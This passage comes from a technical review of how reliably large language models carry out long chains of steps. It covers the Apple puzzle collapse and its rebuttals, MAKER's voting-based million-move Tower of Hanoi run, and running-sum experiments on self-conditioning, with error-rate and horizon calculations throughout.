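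Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs anyway, on a solvable puzzle of 11 moves, with the first wrong move around the fourth. This reply is sound for the models they tested, and it also limits how much compounding errors can explain. Success would fall to 5% over 11 moves only if the error rate were about 24% per move. For Checker Jumping, which the models failed at 24 moves, the rate would be about 12%. Both rates are far above anything in the Tower of Hanoi results, so the models must have had trouble finding the right moves as well as carrying out a long series of them. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles in training.

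When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-seat boat. It did worst with five pairs and three seats, but reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with four seats. The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. To solve it 90% of the time, a model can make an error on only about 0.05% of crossings.

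The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of task length here, and one error rate can't describe the puzzle at every setting. Lawsen makes a similar complaint about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the scoring accepted either.

### Asking for a program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in answers of under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

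Asking for a program instead of the moves changes the task. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks requires 32,767 correct moves, while the program takes a few lines and leaves the moves to a computer. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong could still write the program perfectly. The result suggests that the models know the method, but it doesn't show that they could work it out, since standard versions of the program are probably in their training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note.

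Finding the method wasn't the models' main obstacle. Adding it to the prompt made little difference, as expected if they already knew how to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which they thought less familiar to the models, and again saw no improvement. That second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure they supplied was a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends, which takes much more work to follow by hand than writing down a known series of steps. The conclusion that models fail in execution is more secure for the Tower of Hanoi, because Raju and Netrapalli supplied a simpler rule and accuracy still fell.

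Khan and colleagues let models run their own code, and they describe a few recorded conversations about the River Crossing puzzle. Without tools, o4-mini failed the version with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved versions with up to five pairs, usually by searching all possible positions.

At 20 pairs and four seats, such a search is no longer practical. GPT-4o followed a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini also began with a flawed plan, but it simulated it, found the error and switched to a method that worked. This is recovery in the sense used earlier, and the scaffold made it possible. The tests show what a model can do with a code interpreter, but they don't change the estimate of how often it errs without one. Each test was also a single conversation, which can't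 establish a success rate, and none involved the Tower of Hanoi.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) uses larger samples and a different task, whose depth can be varied. At a depth of 255 and without tools, one frontier model, Sol, answered 1 question in 100 correctly, and another, Opus, answered none. All the requests ran to completion, so interrupted runs didn't cause the failures. With code execution, 44 of 50 answers (88%) were correct. Newer models can thus still collapse on long chains of operations when they work without tools, and tools can greatly increase the depth at which they collapse.

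Whether tools belong in the test depends on what someone wants to learn. Shojaee and colleagues compare their puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher wants to see whether they understand the subject. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why the language model should be judged alone when even ordinary chatbots have a code interpreter. Both positions are reasonable, but a result obtained with tools can't correct an error rate measured without them. Khan and colleagues sensibly propose testing models with and without tools.

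### Later models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on nine tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reliably produced valid solutions up to the fifth or sixth level on most tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, typically collapsed between the first and third levels on tasks with many constraints or planning steps. The Tower of Hanoi was among the tasks on which models got furthest, while they failed earlier on Checker Jumping.

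The point of collapse has therefore moved since 2025 but hasn't disappeared, and the order of the puzzles looks similar. The study summarises each model by the highest level it solves reliably, which is a failure horizon. This doesn't show whether newer models make fewer errors per move or make errors at the same rate but break down later. A model with a constant error rate would need to cut that rate fourfold to solve the Tower of Hanoi with two more disks, but a model could also gain those disks by breaking down later, without any cut. Counting errors per move at several sizes, including small ones, would help distinguish the two.

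*Lost in Context* suggests one way a model's failure horizon could lengthen without the model becoming more accurate. If most of an older model's failures came from stopping early, training its successor to keep going would let it finish more long puzzles even if it made just as many mistakes per move. Stopping early accounts for a smaller share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, which is consistent with this explanation. The share alone can't confirm it, though, because it also depends on how many other failures each model had.

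### What the rebuttals refuted

Only the River Crossing scores for six or more pairs were plainly wrong, but the Tower of Hanoi scores above 12 disks were worthless as evidence about reasoning because no model could have fitted a full list of moves within the output limit. The collapse at seven to nine disks remains after correcting for both problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a similar size even when each answer was short, so the critics are wrong to claim that the collapse was mainly an artefact of output limits.

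The conclusion Apple's researchers drew from the collapse is much less secure. They wrote that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", but a drop in accuracy as disks are added can't establish that, because a model that applied the right method with a small error rate per move would show the same drop. The rebuttals didn't prove that the models have these capabilities either. A model may write a correct Lua program from memory, and one that makes more mistakes per move as the stack grows isn't applying the method equally well at every size. In a study of running sums discussed later, Sinha and colleagues separate planning from execution more cleanly by giving the model the plan and scoring each step.

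The decline in thinking tokens is real, but the evidence doesn't show that it reflects a "fundamental" limit. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person who sees that a problem is too long to do by hand and stops trying. The measurements don't distinguish that from an inability to use more working. Testing the difference would require making the models write more and seeing whether accuracy improved. Such limits may also shrink in larger models. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* observes that many weaknesses identified in earlier critiques of language models seem to have lessened as the models grew.

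In 2025, leading reasoning models couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves without tools, even when given the method. This narrower finding best withstands the criticism, but it concerns particular models working alone. A different scaffold can change the result, as when a system called MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle by voting on every move.

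## The million-move Tower of Hanoi run

The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, about a thousand times as many as the ten-disk puzzle that the models Apple tested couldn't solve. MAKER finished it in November 2025 without a wrong move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), who built MAKER at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, to choose the moves. The model still made mistakes during the run, but the surrounding software used voting to reject them.

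### How MAKER works

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks, and the usual strategy of moving the smallest disk on every other turn. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. Each prompt omits earlier moves, so the prompts don't grow during the run.

For each move, MAKER collects answers to the same prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. In the 20-disk run k was 3, so MAKER accepted a move after three answers if they all matched, but needed at least five if one differed.

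Before counting a vote, MAKER discards answers longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this "red-flagging". Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The format check also rejects any position that doesn't list all 20 disks exactly once, but it doesn't test whether a move is legal.

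Meyerson and colleagues report progress by rounds of voting across all the moves, which suggests that they ran the moves in batches from positions they already knew, rather than one after another. This makes no difference to a flawless run, because if every accepted answer is correct, a chain of calls would have passed through the same positions.

### The voting formula

Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If its answers are independent of each other, the chance that the correct one wins the vote is

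P(correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins contains k more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote for its opposite gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. Voting therefore raises the odds on the correct answer to the kth power. If the wrong votes are split among several answers, the correct answer is even more likely to win, so Meyerson and colleagues treat a single wrong alternative as the worst case.

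At an error rate of 1 in 500, the odds on a correct answer are 499 to 1. With k = 3 they become 499³ to 1, or about 124 million to 1, which is an error rate of about 8 in a billion.

| k | Error rate after voting | 50% horizon in moves | Success over 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | 346 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 173,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 86 million | 99.2% |
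| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 43 billion | 99.998% |

Raising k by one multiplies the horizon by about 500, so the k a task requires grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. The number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of moves.

Voting on longer stretches is much less efficient, because two answers have to agree on every move in the stretch. Under the paper's cost formula, a system with this error rate would cost about 1,000 times as much if it asked for 3,460 moves per call instead of one.

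The model's own error rate stays at 1 in 500 in every row of the table, while the system's error rate falls. MAKER needed at least 3.1 million answers for the full run, and at the error rates that Meyerson and colleagues measured, roughly 3,000 to 7,000 of them would have been wrong. The "zero errors" in the title refers to the moves that MAKER accepted.

Voting also amplifies improvements in the model. With k = 3, halving the model's error rate cuts the system's error rate to about one-eighth, which makes the horizon about eight times as long. Someone who saw only the two horizons and applied pⁿ would conclude that the model's own error rate had fallen to one-eighth.

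### How often the model was wrong

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on single moves, without red-flagging, before the full run. The error rate of gpt-4.1-mini was 0.22% at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.40% at a temperature of 1. The reasoning model o3-mini had a slightly lower error rate, 0.18%, but they projected that the full puzzle would cost $9,400 with o3-mini and $3,500 with gpt-4.1-mini. With an error rate of 0.22% and k = 3, the voting formula gives a 98.9% chance of finishing.

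The error rates stayed about level as disks were added, but in the Apple tests, Claude went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. This may be because Claude had to track the position over a long answer, while MAKER's prompts restated it for every move. If so, a tall stack isn't hard in itself. The two studies used different models, though, so this comparison can't settle the question.

Other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of moves wrong and gpt-4.1-nano got 36% wrong. The formula implies that even gpt-4.1-nano could finish the puzzle with k = 29. This projection is doubtful because the 36% average might include many moves that the model nearly always gets wrong, and extra votes would not correct those mistakes.

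### Whether the errors were independent

Voting works only if a model that gets a move wrong once is likely to get it right on the next attempt. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It never got the same move wrong twice.

The lack of overlap is what we would expect if errors were independent. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would contain about 22 errors, and the two runs would have only a 5% chance of any overlap. But 10,000 moves are too few to rule out harmful clustering. Suppose all the errors fell on 2.2% of the moves, and the model got each of those wrong 10% of the time. The average would still be 0.22%, and two runs would show no overlap about 11% of the time. Yet after voting with k = 3, the full puzzle would contain about 32 wrong moves. The flawless run is better evidence against clustering on this scale than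 the earlier test.

Some clustering did appear in the full run. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. If all moves were equally difficult, they would expect one or two at most. They found many more when they allowed long answers, especially if software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Red-flagging lowered the count, which is why they think it may be essential on long tasks. It had much less effect on the average error rate, because few answers were long.

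The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. One peg held only disk 13, another had disk 1 on top, and the third had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk on the third peg and moved disk 13 there. One answer listed disk 13 at the bottom of that peg and another listed it at the top, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. Both positions break the rules of the puzzle, and a few lines of code could have rejected them. With further samples, the correct answer kept extending its lead.

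### What one flawless run proves

A system that makes no errors in n independent steps may still have an error rate above zero. An error rate of q would leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors if (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so q is about 3/n. The system's error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the *rule of three*.

For MAKER, that limit is 2.9 errors per million moves, which implies a 50% horizon of at least 243,000 moves, even though the underlying model gets 1 move in 450 wrong. But the limit is about 350 times the 8 errors per billion moves that the voting formula gives for an error rate of 1 in 500. Confirming the lower figure directly would take about 355 flawless runs.

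The run can also be counted as one attempt at a single task. One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. This restates the same limit, since (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance of completing the run. To show a success rate of at least 90%, Meyerson and colleagues would need 29 successes in a row, at a projected cost of about $100,000.

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average error rate, but a low average can hide one very difficult move. If the vote failed half the time on move 10,241 and never failed elsewhere, the average would be about 1 error in 2 million moves. That is well within the limit, but half of all runs would fail.

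The case for a success rate near 99% therefore depends on the voting records as well as the outcome. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have produced a flawless run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as "zero observed errors", which is more careful than the wording of the original title.

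### Whether the run overturns Apple's result

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's announcement of the run, presents MAKER as an answer to the collapse that Apple's researchers reported. It suggests that the problem may lie in how the work is structured rather than in how models think. Meyerson and colleagues are more cautious and leave aside whether the models really reason.

Apple tested whether one model could write out the whole solution in a single answer. For MAKER, people supplied the strategy and defined each step as one move, while software tracked the position and compared the answers. The strategy is unlikely to explain the difference. The models Apple tested also failed when the prompt included the method, and Meyerson and colleagues note that models most often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. The remaining differences are the division into single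 moves and the voting. Division alone would leave gpt-4.1-mini's error rate at 0.22% per move.

That error rate implies a 50% horizon of about 315 moves, which falls between the lengths of the eight-disk and nine-disk puzzles. The reasoning models in Apple's study collapsed in the same range. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and Meyerson and colleagues measured errors on isolated moves that started from correct positions. The same caution applies to their main chart, which compares MAKER's million moves with single-model horizons calculated from such error rates. Still, their measurements give no reason to doubt that models working alone fail after a few hundred moves.

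The run does refute the broader claim that a system built from such models must also fail after a few hundred moves. A system can have a very long horizon even if the model it uses has a short one.

### Which tasks allow this kind of voting

The Tower of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The steps are obvious, a short description of the position contains everything the next call needs, and the strategy allows only one correct move each time. Correct answers therefore match exactly, so software can count matching answers without checking which one is right.

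Many tasks lack these features. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so correct answers to a programming task may each get one vote while a common mistake gets several. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to check whether two answers are equivalent, but that model would make errors too.

Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real work rarely comes with known boundaries between steps, and that repeated sampling is expensive. The first objection is more serious, because voting cannot correct a bad division of the task, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they took the definition of a step as given. As for the second, $3,500 is a lot for a puzzle that a short program can solve, but the cost is easier to defend where errors are expensive.

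Passing work from one call to the next can also lose information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls this loss the "handoff tax" and measures it on a ledger reconciliation task, where later entries can depend on much earlier ones. The Tower of Hanoi has almost no such loss, because a correct move never depends on anything earlier than the previous move.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond known plans by testing a version of MAKER on multiplication, which Dziri and colleagues had found difficult for language models. In this version, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and further calls voted on the proposals and on the answers. Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. The model supplied part of the plan itself, but these problems are far shorter than the 20-disk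 puzzle.

### Steps that voting can't fix

The clearest evidence of a limit comes from Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the solution strategy and asked for one move per call, with the same voting rule and k = 3. With o4-mini, this approach failed beyond 11 checkers per side. The puzzle takes only 143 moves with 11 checkers per side and 168 with 12.

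The failure depends on the error rate for each move, not the average. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, so the correct answer could be expected to win every vote. On Checker Jumping, the error rate was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few. When the most common answer is wrong, more votes make the system more likely to accept it.

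On the two hardest moves for o4-mini with 13 checkers per side, it usually left out a checker from a long row of identical ones when writing out the new position. Pushkin and Abbé did not use red-flagging and doubt that it would catch errors the model makes with confidence. Red-flagging would probably catch these particular errors, though, because MAKER's format check for the Tower of Hanoi already rejects positions with a missing disk, and a count of the checkers could catch a missing checker in the same way. Their experiment is therefore a good test of voting but doesn't test all of MAKER.

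LEAD proposes a remedy of the same name, which has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagree, and combines predictions that started from different positions. A move that is hard to predict as the first in an answer can be easier as the second or third. The method solved the puzzle with 13 checkers per side in 76% of runs, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors that one model repeats across its answers.

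*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general limit on majority voting. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In some tasks, repeated answers hardly differ. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used Claude to predict how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Five runs were no more accurate than one on the groups it predicted worst.

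Even rare shared errors matter over a million steps. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, all the votes on a step are copies of a single answer with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. The system's error rate then can't fall below ρ times the model's own error rate, however many votes it collects. If the model errs on 1 step in 500 and ρ is 12%, their illustrative value, the 50% horizon can't exceed about 2,900 moves. A 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle would require a ρ below about 1 in 40,000.

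## Running sums in which every step is scored

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on isolated moves that started from correct positions, so their test can't show whether a model becomes less accurate during a long run. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a test that can detect such a decline, using a task so simple that software can score every step. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

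They also wanted to settle part of the argument over Apple's puzzles. They distinguish *planning*, deciding what operations to carry out and in what order, from *execution*, carrying them out. They think the models Apple tested clearly knew the plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to execute it. To test execution alone, they designed a task in which the question includes the plan.

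### The task

Each run starts with a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one or more of the words and replies with the running total so far. If it receives "table" (40) on the first turn and "river" (−15) on the second, the correct replies are 40 and 25. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to look up each number and add it.

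In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues ran each model 100 times, giving it one word per turn and telling it to reply with only the total and no working. They also tested the parts of the task separately. Over long runs, models were almost perfect at just looking up numbers or just adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, and faster in the full task. The difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping a total up to date while looking up numbers.

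### Scoring a step when the total is already wrong

A step counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its last reply, even if that reply was wrong. Like the local errors in the multiplication study by Dziri and colleagues, this measure counts each mistake once and ignores the wrong totals that follow from it.

In the step scores, this rule counts a model's recovery from a mistake as a new error. Suppose the correct total is 50, the model has replied 60, and the next number is 7. If the model now replies 57, the true total, the step counts as wrong because 57 isn't 7 more than 60. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that recovery earns no credit in the whole-run score either.

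Replies in the wrong format also count as errors. These were a minority, but Qwen3-8B made more of them than the other models because it tried to write out the addition in the space reserved for the answer.

### How accuracy changed over a run

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. All except the smallest in each family got the first turn right in every run. The share of runs without a mistake then fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

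Larger models had longer horizons, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a formula to this trend, because they had at most four model sizes per family.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, which conflicts with a constant error rate. The whole-run figures are further evidence against one. Qwen3-32B would need a constant error rate of at least 4.5% per turn to fall below 50% within 15 turns, and at that rate the chance of 100 first turns with no errors is only about 1%.

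The first turn is easier than the rest, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to reply with the number in the dictionary. The totals also tend to move away from zero, typically reaching several hundred by turn 100, which makes the additions slightly harder. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder steps rather than the length of the run.

### Why equal first-turn scores can hide different horizons

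A perfect score on 100 first turns is weak evidence about the horizon. A model with a constant error rate of 0.1% would get that score 90% of the time, and one with an error rate of 2% would still get it 13% of the time. Their 50% horizons would be 693 turns and 34 turns. Telling them apart by first turns alone would take many more runs.

More runs won't solve the problem if the hazard changes after the first turn. Two models might never fail on turn one and then have hazards of 1% and 5% on every later turn. Their horizons would be about 70 and 15 turns, but their first-turn scores would be identical however many runs were sampled.

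In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a short test predicts a long one. They use success rates on a task's separate stages to predict the success rate on the full task. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate. If the stages predict 80% success and the system achieves 40%, the residual is ln(2), or about 0.69. A residual of zero means that ordinary compounding explains the result.

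Peng and colleagues insist that the short stages match the long task in the system used, the information given and the budget allowed. The first turn of a running sum fails that condition because it involves no addition. A matched test would start from a correct, nonzero total. They also warn that the residual measures the size of a mismatch but doesn't identify its cause.

Small differences per stage still have large effects in newer models. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into segments and reports average pass rates per segment of 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The first model passes all six segments in 47% of runs, and the second in 16%. These figures aren't evidence of a constant error rate, because the averages are geometric means. Raising one to the sixth power gives the overall pass rate even if the model did much worse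 on the last segment than on the first.

### Replacing the history

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline in per-turn accuracy. The model's context gets longer, which may make the model less accurate whatever the context contains. The context also accumulates the model's own mistakes, which may lead it to make more. In an ordinary run, both happen at once.

To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from other causes of decline, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and scored the model's next reply. At turn 100, histories with and without mistakes have the same number of turns, so a difference in accuracy must come from the mistakes. When the history is fully correct, a decline between the first turn and turn 100 must come from the longer context, the harder additions,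 or both.

With a correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models did better at turn 100 when the history was correct. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect. But they also became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. So greater size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, though not self-conditioning.

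Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why size doesn't help. The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't test it.

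*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small models that use tools. They tend to repeat a call that has just failed, especially if it has failed two or three times. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, and telling the model not to repeat the call made repetition slightly more likely. Having the failed call in the context seems to matter more than the wording around it. Copying a particular string differs from making a new mistake in a sum, though, so the two effects may have different causes.

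### Whether self-conditioning shortens the horizon

Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon in this task, because a run fails at its first mistake. The mistakes that limit Qwen3-32B to a horizon of less than 15 turns must therefore all follow a correct history.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns after a correct history and on 20% once it has made any mistake. Its 50% horizon is 69 turns, the same as it would be without self-conditioning. By turn 100, most runs contain a mistake, and the error rate at that turn, averaged across runs, is 13%. Putting that average into the formula for a constant error rate would give a horizon of about 5 turns.

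Removing self-conditioning from this model would greatly improve its step scores late in a run but leave its horizon at 69 turns. Accuracy with a correct history, measured at several points in the run, predicts the horizon better than those scores do. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes further mistakes likely before the model has repaired the first. Sinha and colleagues found signs of something similar in failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks, although wrong steps are harder to identify in those tasks.

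### What thinking fixes

Reasoning models behaved differently. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier reply was wrong.

Under the scoring rule, a correct turn after a wrong history means the model added the new number correctly to a wrong total. The result therefore shows that earlier mistakes didn't cause new ones, but it doesn't show that the models corrected the earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, because a model can only continue a running total by using its last answer or by adding up all the numbers again.

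The researchers offer two possible reasons for the improvement. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the habit of continuing whatever is in the context. The software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce the influence of the history. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their working step by step did not stop them from conditioning on their mistakes, but this test is less clear because the researchers had to invent the earlier working as well as the earlier answers.

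Gemma3-12B also sustained its accuracy for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the benefit increased as they kept fewer. This works because each step requires only the last total and the new word. The Tower of Hanoi has the same property, which lets MAKER leave earlier moves out of its prompts. In a task where turn 90 depends on something said at turn 3, deleting old turns could introduce errors.

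Asking models to check their previous total at each turn helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Voting helped Gemma3-12B little, although it had a large effect in MAKER. With one word per turn, the gain was minimal, probably because the model repeated the same mistakes across attempts. With two words per turn, voting worked much less well than letting the model write out its working, even though both used about the same number of tokens. Models that answered directly almost always failed these turns, so there were few right answers to vote for.

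### Long sums in a single answer

Putting more words in each turn also increases the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, managed about 200.

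The table gives the results for four other thinking models. The last column is the constant error rate that would produce 80% success at that length.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Constant error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These figures are from 2025, and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 have since succeeded the ones tested. The figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 runs for the most advanced models. Forty correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true success rate from 67% to 89%. With a constant error rate, that range would put GPT-5's 80% horizon between about 1,200 and 4,200 words. The difference between Claude and Grok is well within the uncertainty, but GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude is too large to dismiss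 if each model had 50 runs.

The error rates in the table are hypothetical because this experiment scored only the final total. GPT-5 may have made fewer mistakes than Claude or caught more of its mistakes before answering. The output limit may also have affected the longest sums. The researchers allowed thinking models 32,000 tokens per turn and say this was sufficient, but that is only about 15 tokens per word for a list of 2,176 words.

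The difficulty of a running sum also depends on how its words are divided into turns. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and varied the number per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn, and badly in between. A horizon measured in steps therefore applies only to one way of grouping the steps into turns.

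### What a running sum leaves out

Sinha and colleagues point out that success at running sums is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. A real agent chooses among many actions, some harder than others, and can often reach its goal by more than one plan. Their results support the narrower claim that models can fail at long tasks even when given the plan and all the knowledge they need. That claim fits Apple's Tower of Hanoi results, but not the failures on River Crossing puzzles of only 11 moves.

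A single-answer sum also doesn't have to be a long task. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle learn to add many of them in parallel, in a fixed number of internal operations. If future models learned to do this, their scores would rise without any improvement in step-by-step execution. The problem doesn't affect the main experiment, where the model sees each word only after replying to the previous one.

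As a safeguard, the researchers repeated the single-answer test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers). Computer scientists generally believe that no fixed number of parallel operations of the same kind can multiply a long chain of matrices. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two. As before, thinking before answering allowed much longer chains.

### Separating the parts of a step

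A single score per turn can't show which part of the work went wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scores the parts separately over runs of 400 steps. At each step, the model receives a record with a short code and two numbers. It replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of a random token. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead of processing the record. The main results come from 20 runs of Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on each of two computers.

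The three parts behaved differently. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps on either computer. On the first computer, the hazard for processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. The hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the last 200.

The questions became harder later in the run, so that rise doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse with time. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in a run, and on the first computer the model missed 28 of 160 such duplicates after step 200. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, which shows no sign of a decline. But it reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Serval's design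 doesn't separate two possible causes of that increase, the length of the context and the number of codes to remember.

Self-conditioning doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the hazard still rose after step 200. This check is based on just five late errors per computer, and Serval chose it after seeing the data.

The count also went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The inserted text had no clear effect on the processing of records. On one computer, 63% of all replies in these runs contained a wrong count, but the hazard was only 0.7% per step. The two figures differ because Serval compares each count with the true one, so a single slip makes every later count wrong until the model recovers. The scoring rule for running sums would treat most of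 those later replies as correct.

To see where the model got its count, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When it was given a reminder of the true count before every later record, it returned to the right number within two steps.

The reminder also counteracted the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when neutral text as long as the reminder followed it, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

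In these tests, the true count came from outside the model, and many real tasks have no such source. MAKER restates the position of the disks before every move, but it takes that position from the answer that won the most recent vote, so the restated position is only as reliable as the voting.

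## Repetitive tasks that show an accuracy cliff

Scoring every step of a run, as in the running sums, shows where a model goes wrong. The shape of the task-length curve separately tests whether the error rate is constant, but this requires success rates at many lengths. Apple's Tower of Hanoi gave few points on the curve because each added disk doubled the number of moves. In *How Focused Are LLMs?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used tasks that can grow by one letter or digit at a time. The revised paper, now titled *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, reports 19 task-length curves, all of which fall more steeply than a constant, independent error rate allows.

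### Letters, digits and Pauli strings

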